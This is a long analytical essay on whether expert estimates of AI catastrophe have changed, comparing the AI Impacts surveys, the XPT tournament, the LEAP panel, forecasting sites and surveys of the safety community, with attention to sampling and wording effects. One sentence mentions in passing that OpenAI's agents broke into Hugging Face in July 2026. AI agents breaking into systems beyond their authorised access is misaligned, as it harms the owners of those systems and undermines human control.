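Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the same round. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or below, half answered 10% or below, and three quarters answered 25% or below. Hanania takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. The spread is also why the average changes so little when some researchers change their minds.

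The share of respondents who would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI development went "much slower" also rose, from 5% to 9%, Portfolio reports. Overall, opinion on speed was evenly split, with 34% for faster, 34% for slower and 29% for the current pace. If a small group became much more worried, that would produce both the increase in "much slower" answers and a modest rise in the mean.

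A matching rise on the overall-impact question would make the case much stronger, because the two questions disagreed last time. Judging by the extinction-or-disempowerment question alone, researchers' average estimate probably rose by one to three points, and only the median doubled.

### Twenty-one months late

AI Impacts collected the 2023 answers in October and published them the following January. It collected the 2024 answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for results more recent than the 5% median, knowing only of the surveys by Zhang and AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later, AI Impacts still described them as forthcoming.

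For most of 2025 and 2026, anyone who cited the latest survey of AI researchers was citing opinions from the autumn of 2023. The respondents behind the 10% median answered nineteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they could not have been reacting to that or to anything else that year. Readers could now easily mistake the figure for a sign that the wider profession agrees with the recent warnings from laboratory staff.

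### Who was invited, and who replied

The most visible change to the pool of respondents came in 2023, when the survey expanded from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to six venues. The additions were ICLR, which specialises in deep learning; JMLR, a journal; and AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more widely. People who work on planning or logic could plausibly have different views of catastrophe from people who train neural networks.

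Grace and colleagues compared respondents from different venues and found that venue had no notable effect on opinion. They report this when discussing forecasts of when AI will master particular tasks, so it applies most directly to dates. The risk answers give some further reassurance, because respondents were randomly assigned different wordings and the estimates fell for one question but not the other. The safest comparison would still use only the NeurIPS and ICML authors from every round. Comparing 2024 with 2023 needs no such restriction, because both surveys cover the same six venues.

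In the 2024 round, AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and then removed 472 (23%) from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the 2023 results included the same share of such people, dropping them in 2024 would explain the whole 2.1-point rise only if their answers had been about 9 points lower than everyone else's (2.1/0.23). That gap is large, but not absurd if many of them had little to do with AI. A smaller gap would explain part of the rise.

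Staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less. The direction of this error is uncertain, and it is likely to be small. If these staff made up 5% of respondents in 2023 and 2% in 2024, and their average estimate was 30%, the fall in their share would lower the overall mean by about 0.4 points and hide a little of the true rise.

The falling response rate is harder to dismiss. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly raised the standard worry about non-response bias. Many AI researchers seem unconcerned about AI's dangers, so they may not have opened a survey about them, and their answers would have differed from those of the researchers who responded.

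Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined, and he told Scientific American that their framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. His case connects criticisms of question framing and non-response, which people usually treat separately, because a question's framing can also affect who answers it. If one researcher like him declined for every ten who took part, and each would have answered 1%, including them would have lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.8%.

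The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to how people used the 2022 round. A popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control rested on answers from 162 of the more than 4,000 people invited. Her objection concerns both the sample's size and its bias. Later rounds addressed the size by collecting more replies, but their response rates were lower, so they did not address the bias.

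The survey team compared response rates across groups and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is evidence against some kinds of bias, such as the bias that would result if researchers from one region had ignored the survey. But nobody can compare the response rates of worried and unworried researchers, because the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. The worried could still have been twice as likely to reply within every region and career stage.

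If the researchers who didn't reply would have given estimates half as high, on average, as those who did, the mean for everyone invited would be 9.3% instead of 16.2% in 2023, and 10.1% instead of 18.3% in 2024. The rise between the two years would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.8, partly because a smaller share of those invited replied in 2024.

Non-response could also raise the mean without anyone changing their mind, but it would have to be quite selective. Suppose there are two kinds of researcher, one whose estimates average 40% and another whose estimates average 8%. For the mean to go from 16.2% to 18.3%, the more worried group must grow from 26% of respondents to 32%. Since the overall response rate fell by a third, this requires the rate to fall by 16% among the worried and 39% among the others. The published figures don't rule that out. A survey team could look for this effect by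 checking whether people who replied only after several reminders gave lower answers than those who replied at once, since late respondents tend to resemble non-respondents.

A single change in the pool of respondents would not easily explain the whole 2.1-point rise between 2023 and 2024, but two together could. The sampling error is also almost as large as the rise. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers' estimates went up, though it is the best available.

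### The arrival date moved much further

The same respondents changed their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) considerably. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the combined forecast was 2059, 36.6 years away. Grace and colleagues later recalculated it as 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The 2023 forecast was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the recalculated date, whereas the forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

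Differences in where respondents studied could explain only part of this 13-year shift. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so a larger share of them in the wider pool would make the combined date earlier. Even if the 2022 sample had included none of them and the 2023 sample had included only them, the date would have moved by about 11 years, and the real change in the mix must have been far smaller. Other forecasts also moved earlier, including the date for automating all occupations, by 48 years to 2116, and 21 of 32 forecasts for specific tasks. The average task forecast moved by only one year, which suggests that respondents revised their expectations for the distant future much more than those for the next decade.

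The HLMI question also shows a large bias cancelling out. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the 50% date 34 years away, while the half who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. That gap is larger than the one between the combined forecasts from 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts gave both formats equal weight in each survey, so the difference between formats could not have caused the shift from 2022 to 2023. Even the slower group in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined forecast from 2022.

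The risk answers were strikingly stable given that the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. These results aren't necessarily inconsistent. The general wording of the risk question has no deadline, so an earlier date raises the estimate only if it makes HLMI more certain or leaves less time to prepare. Many safety researchers think the lost time matters a great deal. If the respondents agreed, their estimates should have risen in 2023, unless something else reassured them by about as much.

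| Rounds | Change in HLMI date | Change in risk answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | Overall-impact median unchanged |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | +0.5 points on the general wording, −5 on overall impact |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | +2.1 points on the general wording |

The largest change in timing estimates came with no clear rise in estimated risk, and a smaller change came with a slight rise. Perhaps researchers needed a year to think through what faster progress would mean. It is just as possible that most of them had never connected the two questions. Cross-sectional data can't distinguish between these explanations, but an analyst with the individual answers could test the second within a single round by checking whether people who expect HLMI soon also give higher estimates of catastrophe.

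### Other polls of researchers in 2025 and 2026

The newest ESPAI answers are almost two years old, but a few smaller polls are more recent. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is consistent with a poll by the technology site Cybernews, in which 39.2% wanted to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. They had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed.

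Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents to the Cybernews poll gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. This does not establish that worry has fallen since the ESPAI's 51% in 2024, because with 103 respondents the poll's margin of error is about 10 points either way, enough to cover both the 2024 figure and the 2023 one. The Cybernews question also has a deadline, refers to a catastrophe where the ESPAI specifies extinction or disempowerment, and went to people from a much more loosely defined pool.

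Another Cybernews result is easier to misuse because it is close to a 2023 ESPAI figure but measures something different. In the Cybernews survey, 9.7% of respondents chose an extremely negative effect on humanity as the outcome they expected from AI. The ESPAI's 9% is the average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, and most of it comes from people who expect something better. If everyone gave such an outcome a 9% chance and thought a good one more likely, the ESPAI would report 9% and Cybernews would report zero.

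Nearly two thirds of the Cybernews respondents also found it at least somewhat plausible that AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Their answers were conditional on a system capable of improving itself, and "plausible" can mean any probability from 1% up.

The wording closest to the ESPAI's comes from a poll by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers gave 60–80%. Others called the risk low, and some said that too little is known for an estimate. An average of the numbers leaves out this last group, so a later poll could show a different average just because more of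 them gave a number.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a much larger survey than the ESPAI, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. This does not necessarily contradict the ESPAI, because the 3% measures how prominent the subject is in researchers' minds. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still answer "disinformation" when asked what worries them most, perhaps because disinformation is already happening. If the team repeats the question, the percentage could rise because more researchers had extinction in mind that month, even if their probabilities hadn't changed.

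## What do forecasting tournaments and panels show?

Researchers lose nothing by giving a careless number in a survey. Forecasting tournaments try to fix this by paying people for accuracy and making them defend their estimates in writing. That may improve the estimates, but it doesn't make them comparable between years. The XPT ran in 2022, and LEAP, a newer panel from the same organiser, asks different people related questions.

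### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster team later merged with an expert team, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts.

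The medians below are from the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
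| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by then is eight times as high. Superforecasters still thought the subject mattered, despite their low probabilities. When the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, they gave AI the largest share both before and after the tournament.

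The extinction threshold mattered a lot in the discussions, where several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the last remote communities, and one pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 18% of their median for catastrophe when the deadline is 2100, but 4% when it is 2050. So even within one group, a ratio for converting catastrophe estimates into extinction estimates works only for the deadline it came from.

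Four months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid for persuasive arguments. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement partly blamed the format. One remembered being on a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waiting over a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning.

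Closer contact didn't produce agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up project on which 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 25 to 100 hours. By the end, the worried group still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

The XPT can't show whether new evidence would have moved its participants more than argument did, because they made their last forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

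A commenter on the announcement cites XPT drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Drop-out can shift a group's median if it is related to members' views. Suppose 100 experts sign up, of whom 60 would put the risk at 1% and 40 at 10%. If 35% of the less worried and 70% of the more worried stay, 21 and 28 people remain. Drop-out is then 51%, and the median rises from 1% to 10%. There is no evidence that drop-out in the XPT was this lopsided, but the experts' medians are more vulnerable to such a shift than the superforecasters'.

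The experts were also an unusual group from the start. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority. The commenter who cited the drop-out rates suspected that experts who agree to spend months on such a tournament are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and proposed testing this with personality questionnaires and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

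### What LEAP asked in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, chosen to resemble the people policymakers would consult. The panel's superforecasters either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open.

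In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An AI error that brought down payment systems for weeks could meet the damage threshold without killing anyone.

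Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance by that year of roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. People will be able to check this forecast fairly soon, unlike an estimate of extinction.

A separate question, with a threshold much closer to the XPT's, was whether AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered it for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

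| AI progress by 2030 | Expert median by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That holds for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

These answers also show the effect of severity more clearly than most comparisons do, because they come from the same panel in the same month. For 2050, the experts' median was 62% for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but at most 5% for the death of 10% of humanity, even assuming rapid progress.

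### Matching 2022 with 2026

The median forecasts for catastrophe were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters in 2022, and 62% and 70% in 2026. These figures don't show that both groups became far more worried, or that superforecasters overtook the experts, because the thresholds differ. The 2022 threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, which is 16 million times the 2026 threshold of 50 deaths. The 2026 financial threshold doesn't require any deaths.

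The question about 10% of humanity is a much better match for the XPT's.

| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | The same | Yes |
| Cause | AI | "Directly caused by AI" | Nearly |
| Deadlines | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | The same | Yes, but almost four years have passed |
| Condition | None | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | No |
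| Experts | AI experts who joined a tournament on existential risk | Experts from four fields | No |
| Expert median by 2100 | 12% | 2% or 10% | |

An expert's estimates for slow and rapid progress still set bounds on their unconditional estimate if the risk in LEAP's moderate scenario lies between the two, as it presumably does. An expert who gives 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress must then have an unconditional estimate between 2% and 10%, whatever probabilities they attach to the scenarios.

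The range narrows if we have some idea of those probabilities. In LEAP's first wave, experts on average expected 28% of panel members to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled the slow scenario, and 23% to choose the rapid one. Treating these shares as rough probabilities leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk with moderate progress is m, the unconditional estimate for 2100 is

> 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10%

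which runs from about 4% when m is 2% to about 8% when m is 10%. The weights come from 2025, and medians don't combine as neatly as one person's answers do, so the range is only a guide.

The difference between the two groups of experts could easily account for the apparent fall in estimates on this calculation, from 12% to somewhere between 4% and 8%. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% and AI experts 12% for the same outcome, deadline and year. LEAP's economists and policy specialists have become more worried if they would have said 3% in 2022, but less worried if they would have said 12%, so neither the direction nor the size of the change is known.

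It would help to know whether LEAP's experts resemble the XPT's in other respects. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree about AI progress, but they may still disagree about risk. In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts for many short-term indicators but disagreed widely about extinction.

Superforecasters would be a better group to compare across the two years. Both projects recruited them from the network around Good Judgment, so some people probably took part in both. The institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't identify these people, and it reports only experts' medians for the 10% question. If the institute asked everyone who answered in 2022 the XPT's original questions again, without any scenario, it could directly measure how each person's answers had changed.

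A further survey of 78 superforecasters after the XPT lets us estimate roughly what such a repeat should show if superforecasters have changed their minds only about when advanced AI will arrive. Their median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The survey defined AGI mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

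The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer arrival forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, even odds that it happens by 2047. That implies a 40% chance of arrival by 2047, so the chance by 2070 should be between 40% and 80%. Multiplying this range by the 2022 conditional risk of 1% gives a 0.4% to 0.8% chance of extinction by that route.

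Superforecasters' estimate could therefore rise from 0.225% to, say, 0.6% without their thinking AGI any more dangerous than they did in 2022. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians and the two definitions of AGI differ.

Superforecasters had good reason to expect AI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that XPT participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored well above their forecasts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

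This doesn't mean that the experts' catastrophe estimates deserve more trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Those questions also covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, so accurate forecasts on those topics could offset a group's mistakes about AI.

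### A baseline from 2008

Timelines of catastrophe estimates often start with an informal survey of participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimates for "superintelligent AI" were a 10% chance that it would kill at least a million people, a 5% chance that it would kill at least a billion and a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction.

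The report doesn't give the number of respondents, although its charts show individual answers as dots. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, and they warn that some blanks may have meant zero. If a quarter of respondents had left the extinction question blank and all of them had meant zero, the median would have been a third of the way up the stated answers, ranked from lowest to highest, instead of halfway.

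Whether estimates rose or fell after 2008 can depend on which later figure is used. The median for extinction was 5% in 2008, compared with 3% among the XPT's AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters. For a billion deaths, the nearest later outcome is the death of 10% of humanity, for which the XPT medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is more than double the 2008 median for a billion deaths, and the superforecasters' is less than half of it.

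In 2008, the median estimate for a billion deaths from superintelligence was the same as the median for extinction, as if a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. In the XPT, the experts' median for extinction was only a quarter of their median for catastrophe. The difference may reflect a change in what people imagined, since the XPT asked about AI in general, which includes systems well short of superintelligence.

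A more natural comparison uses another figure from the same conference, the 19% median for human extinction from any cause before 2100. The 2026 summit survey also did not specify a cause, had the same deadline and went to people interested in existential risk. Its median was 25%, but it counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The six-point increase is small enough that the differences in wording and attendance could explain it.

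In the Oxford survey, people at a specialist conference gave single-digit probabilities of extinction by AI fourteen years before ChatGPT, so a 5% answer in a later survey isn't by itself a sign of recent alarm. AI researchers' medians in later surveys were often 5%, but the Oxford survey can't be the first point of a trend among them because its participants came for a conference on catastrophe.

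### Why forecasting sites don't settle the matter

Unlike most surveys, a forecasting site such as Metaculus lets members change their forecasts whenever they like, usually keeps the wording the same, and can record the group's forecast every day. Hadshar quotes two Metaculus forecasts for 2100, a 3.99% chance that an AI failure reduces the human population by more than 10% and a 1.9% chance that it does so by more than 95%. Each is a single reading, so they can't show a trend.

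A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, so the 1.9% figure covers many disasters that the XPT didn't count as extinction. The ratio between the two values implies that nearly half of the AI catastrophes that pass the lower threshold would also pass the higher one. The XPT's experts put the probability of extinction at only a quarter of the probability of catastrophe.

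A full history would still be hard to interpret because of the way sites reward accuracy. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of

> p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The expected score is highest when the reported probability, q, equals the probability the forecaster believes, p, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. But nobody would be alive to receive a score after human extinction, so the first term drops out of the calculation. What remains is highest when q is zero. Someone who wanted only to maximise the points they would live to receive should therefore report 0%, whatever they believed.

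Having forecasters bet money doesn't solve the problem. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2100 is worth less than 3 cents in 2026 at an interest rate of 5%, because the buyer must wait 74 years. A trader who puts the risk of extinction at 2% would pay about 2.65 cents, and one who puts it at 10% would pay about 2.43 cents. Trading costs could easily exceed the difference.

Many people on forecasting sites probably answer honestly anyway, out of interest or pride. If the scoring problem lowers every estimate by the same factor, the ratio between estimates at two dates is still right. But the problem affects forecasts of extinction more than forecasts of smaller disasters, since most forecasters would survive the death of 10% of humanity. Part of the gap between a site's forecasts for the two outcomes could therefore come from the scoring.

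Turnover is a bigger problem for the trend, because a month of alarming news can attract worried newcomers, who raise the group's forecast even if no existing member changes theirs. The trend also depends on how the site treats inactive members. If it counts their last forecasts indefinitely, people who left years ago make the group's forecast slower to change. If it favours recent forecasts, the few members who update most often have the most influence.

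Groups of forecasters with good records can still disagree about AI risk. A commenter on the XPT announcement noted that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which both did well in a yearly forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

The XPT used "reciprocal scoring" to get around the payment problem. For deadlines after 2030, participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy, so it could pay them without waiting for the outcomes. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for the whole group, but that fifth was only five people.

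Hadshar gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that the best forecasters were the least worried. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly measure how well they know one another's opinions.

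### What a panel solves

LEAP avoids much of the turnover problem by following the same people. It repeated a question for the first time in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, nine months after the original answers. The question was how important AI will be to society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

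Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the comparison includes only these people, newcomers can't explain the rises. But the question is about AI's importance rather than its danger, so a forecaster who came to expect AI to cure most diseases would also have moved up the scale.

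An average can hide a lot of movement in individual forecasts. Of those who took part, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one. Perhaps most of the large changes occurred because people answer slightly differently on different days. If this variation explains all of the 11% who went down, and moved as many people up, only about 4% had a large and genuine increase.

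Catastrophe estimates would probably be even noisier. The institute could estimate this noise by asking the question twice within a few weeks, because beliefs should change little in that time. It could then subtract the noise from the changes it sees over a year.

People still leave panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report includes 277 experts, 82% of the 339 that Murphy and colleagues describe. Comparing only those who answer both times removes the effect of changes in who responds, but the result then applies only to people who stay.

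Repeated questioning may also change the people who answer. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their forecasts. At that pace, completing all nine waves would take more than six hours. Most others in their profession have presumably never done anything similar, so the panel's views could drift away from the profession's. Members may also remember their previous answers and repeat them to seem consistent, which would hide real changes in their opinions.

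LEAP recruited its first experts in 2025, so it also can't show whether the same people became more worried after ChatGPT appeared. The original members' answers won't show what researchers who enter the field in 2027 believe, either. The institute could reduce both drift and ageing by recruiting a fresh group every year, much as the General Social Survey did with its rolling panel. If new and old members answered the same question differently in the same month, the difference would show how far the panel had moved from the people it was meant to represent, although newcomers might also differ because they had entered the field later.

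## Did the AI safety community change its mind, or did its membership change?

LEAP surveys the same forecasters in each wave, but each survey of people who work on AI safety reached a different group, usually whoever belonged to certain organisations or attended a certain event that year. A change in the average between those surveys may therefore come from who was surveyed instead of from people changing their minds.

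### Three surveys in six years

In August 2020, the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Most of it concerned which scenario would be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe, but it also asked for the overall chance of one.

Nine months later, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

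The third survey, from February 2026, went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field.

| | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | Researchers at a dozen organisations, and some independent ones | Staff of six organisations, and people who had recently left OpenAI | Attendees of one summit |
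| Answers | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Drastic loss of the future's value | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI, including its misuse and its role in wars | (1) Too little safety research; (2) AI not doing what its deployers wanted | None named |
| Deadline | None | None | Before 2100 |
| Median | 10% | (1) 20%; (2) 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | (1) 30%; (2) 40% | 34% |

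These figures show no clear rise in the community's estimates after 2021. Compared with the answers to Bensinger's second question, the median fell from 30% to 25% and the mean from 40% to 34%. Compared with the answers to his first question, the median rose by about 5 points and the mean by about 4. If the 2021 answers were as spread out as the 2026 ones, the margin of sampling error for either change in the mean is about ±10 points, so neither change is clearly different from zero. The impression of a rise comes from comparing the surveys with the lower estimates that individuals such as Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith had published.

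Neither of Bensinger's questions closely matches the 2026 one. To explain the first, he asked people to compare our future with one in which ten thousand top researchers worked on AI safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Someone who thinks even this effort would fail, or that companies would ignore its results, should give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

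The outcome is also vague in both years. A respondent in 2021 pointed out that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one available, and said their answer was a compromise between that reading and the destruction of the world. In 2026, several attendees said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human values kept a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A group's average could change even if its views did not, because the 2021 question was about the value of the future and the 2026 question was about survival and control.

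The 2026 sample also has a selection problem. A critic commenting on the results guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and the organiser agreed that the event selects for a certain outlook. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that such an event should include, among them MIRI, the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. A later summit with a different guest list could therefore produce a different median even if the community had not changed.

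### A 17-point difference in nine months

The 2020 and 2021 surveys show how much the choice of respondents and format can matter. Four organisations were on both mailing lists: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy. The 2020 question also counted misuse and war, so its answers should have been higher. But its mean was 23% and its median 10%, compared with 40% and 30% for Bensinger's second question.

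That is a much larger difference than any between 2021 and 2026, and probably too large to be due to chance. It's also hard to believe that the community's concern nearly doubled between August and May.

Part of the difference comes from who replied. Bensinger worked at MIRI, as did 5 of the 27 respondents who told him their affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey.

| Respondents in 2021 | People | Mean on the second question |
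|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% |
| Other named organisations | 22 | 28% |
| No organisation given | 17 | 45% |
| Everyone | 44 | 40% |

Without the five people from MIRI, the mean would have been 35%, so they account for about 5 of the 17 points, or somewhat more if other MIRI staff left the affiliation blank. The answer format may explain some of the rest. In 2020, respondents chose from a list weighted towards low answers, with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. He also warned that some respondents had followed an online discussion in which he argued that the risk was high.

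In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted his description (58%) did so. He thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also that it cast doubt on his original estimate. With 19 people, the margin of error is about 22 points, which puts 80% at about the edge of that range. Nobody had asked the question in 2017, so there is no earlier survey result to compare.

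### Splitting a change into two parts

If an analyst knows which groups the respondents belong to, a standard method can separate changes of opinion from changes of membership. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa set it out in 1955 for comparing rates between populations with different make-ups. Let s be a group's share of the respondents and m its mean answer, with 1 and 2 marking the two surveys. Then

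> change in average = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

Each sum runs over all the groups. The first is the composition part, which is zero if every group keeps its share. The second is the within-group part, which is zero if every group keeps its mean.

Suppose a field has 100 veterans, with at least five years' experience, and 50 newcomers. The veterans' mean estimate is 30% and the newcomers' is 10%. A few years later, the field still has 100 veterans, whose mean estimate is now 35%, but it has 500 newcomers, whose mean estimate is now 15%.

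| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 100 people, 30% | 100 people, 35% |
| Newcomers | 50 people, 10% | 500 people, 15% |
| Veterans' share | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of everyone | 23.3% | 18.3% |

The average estimate fell by 5 points although both groups' estimates rose by 5 points. The change in composition lowered the average by 10 points. The veterans' share fell by 50 points and their mean estimate over the two surveys was 32.5%, which gives −0.5 × 32.5, or −16.25. The newcomers' share rose by 50 points and their mean was 12.5%, which gives +6.25. The change within groups raised the average by 5 points, because both groups' estimates rose by 5 points and their average shares add up to one.

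Averaging the two surveys matters when the groups change by different amounts. Suppose the veterans had gone from 30% to 40% while the newcomers stayed at 10%. The composition part would be −10 percentage points using the first survey's means and −15 using the second's. Kitagawa's formula gives the average, −12.5, which is a reasonable convention, but the data don't establish that it is the correct figure.

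The split also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. In the example, "veteran" means someone with five years' experience, so some of the first survey's newcomers have become veterans by the second. A veteran mean that rises from 30% to 35% could then come from promotion alone, if the people who moved up were more worried than the rest. Grouping people by the year they joined avoids this. But anyone who joined after the first survey has no earlier answer, so the formula needs a simpler form:

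> change in average = (V₂ − V₁) + n × (N − V₂)

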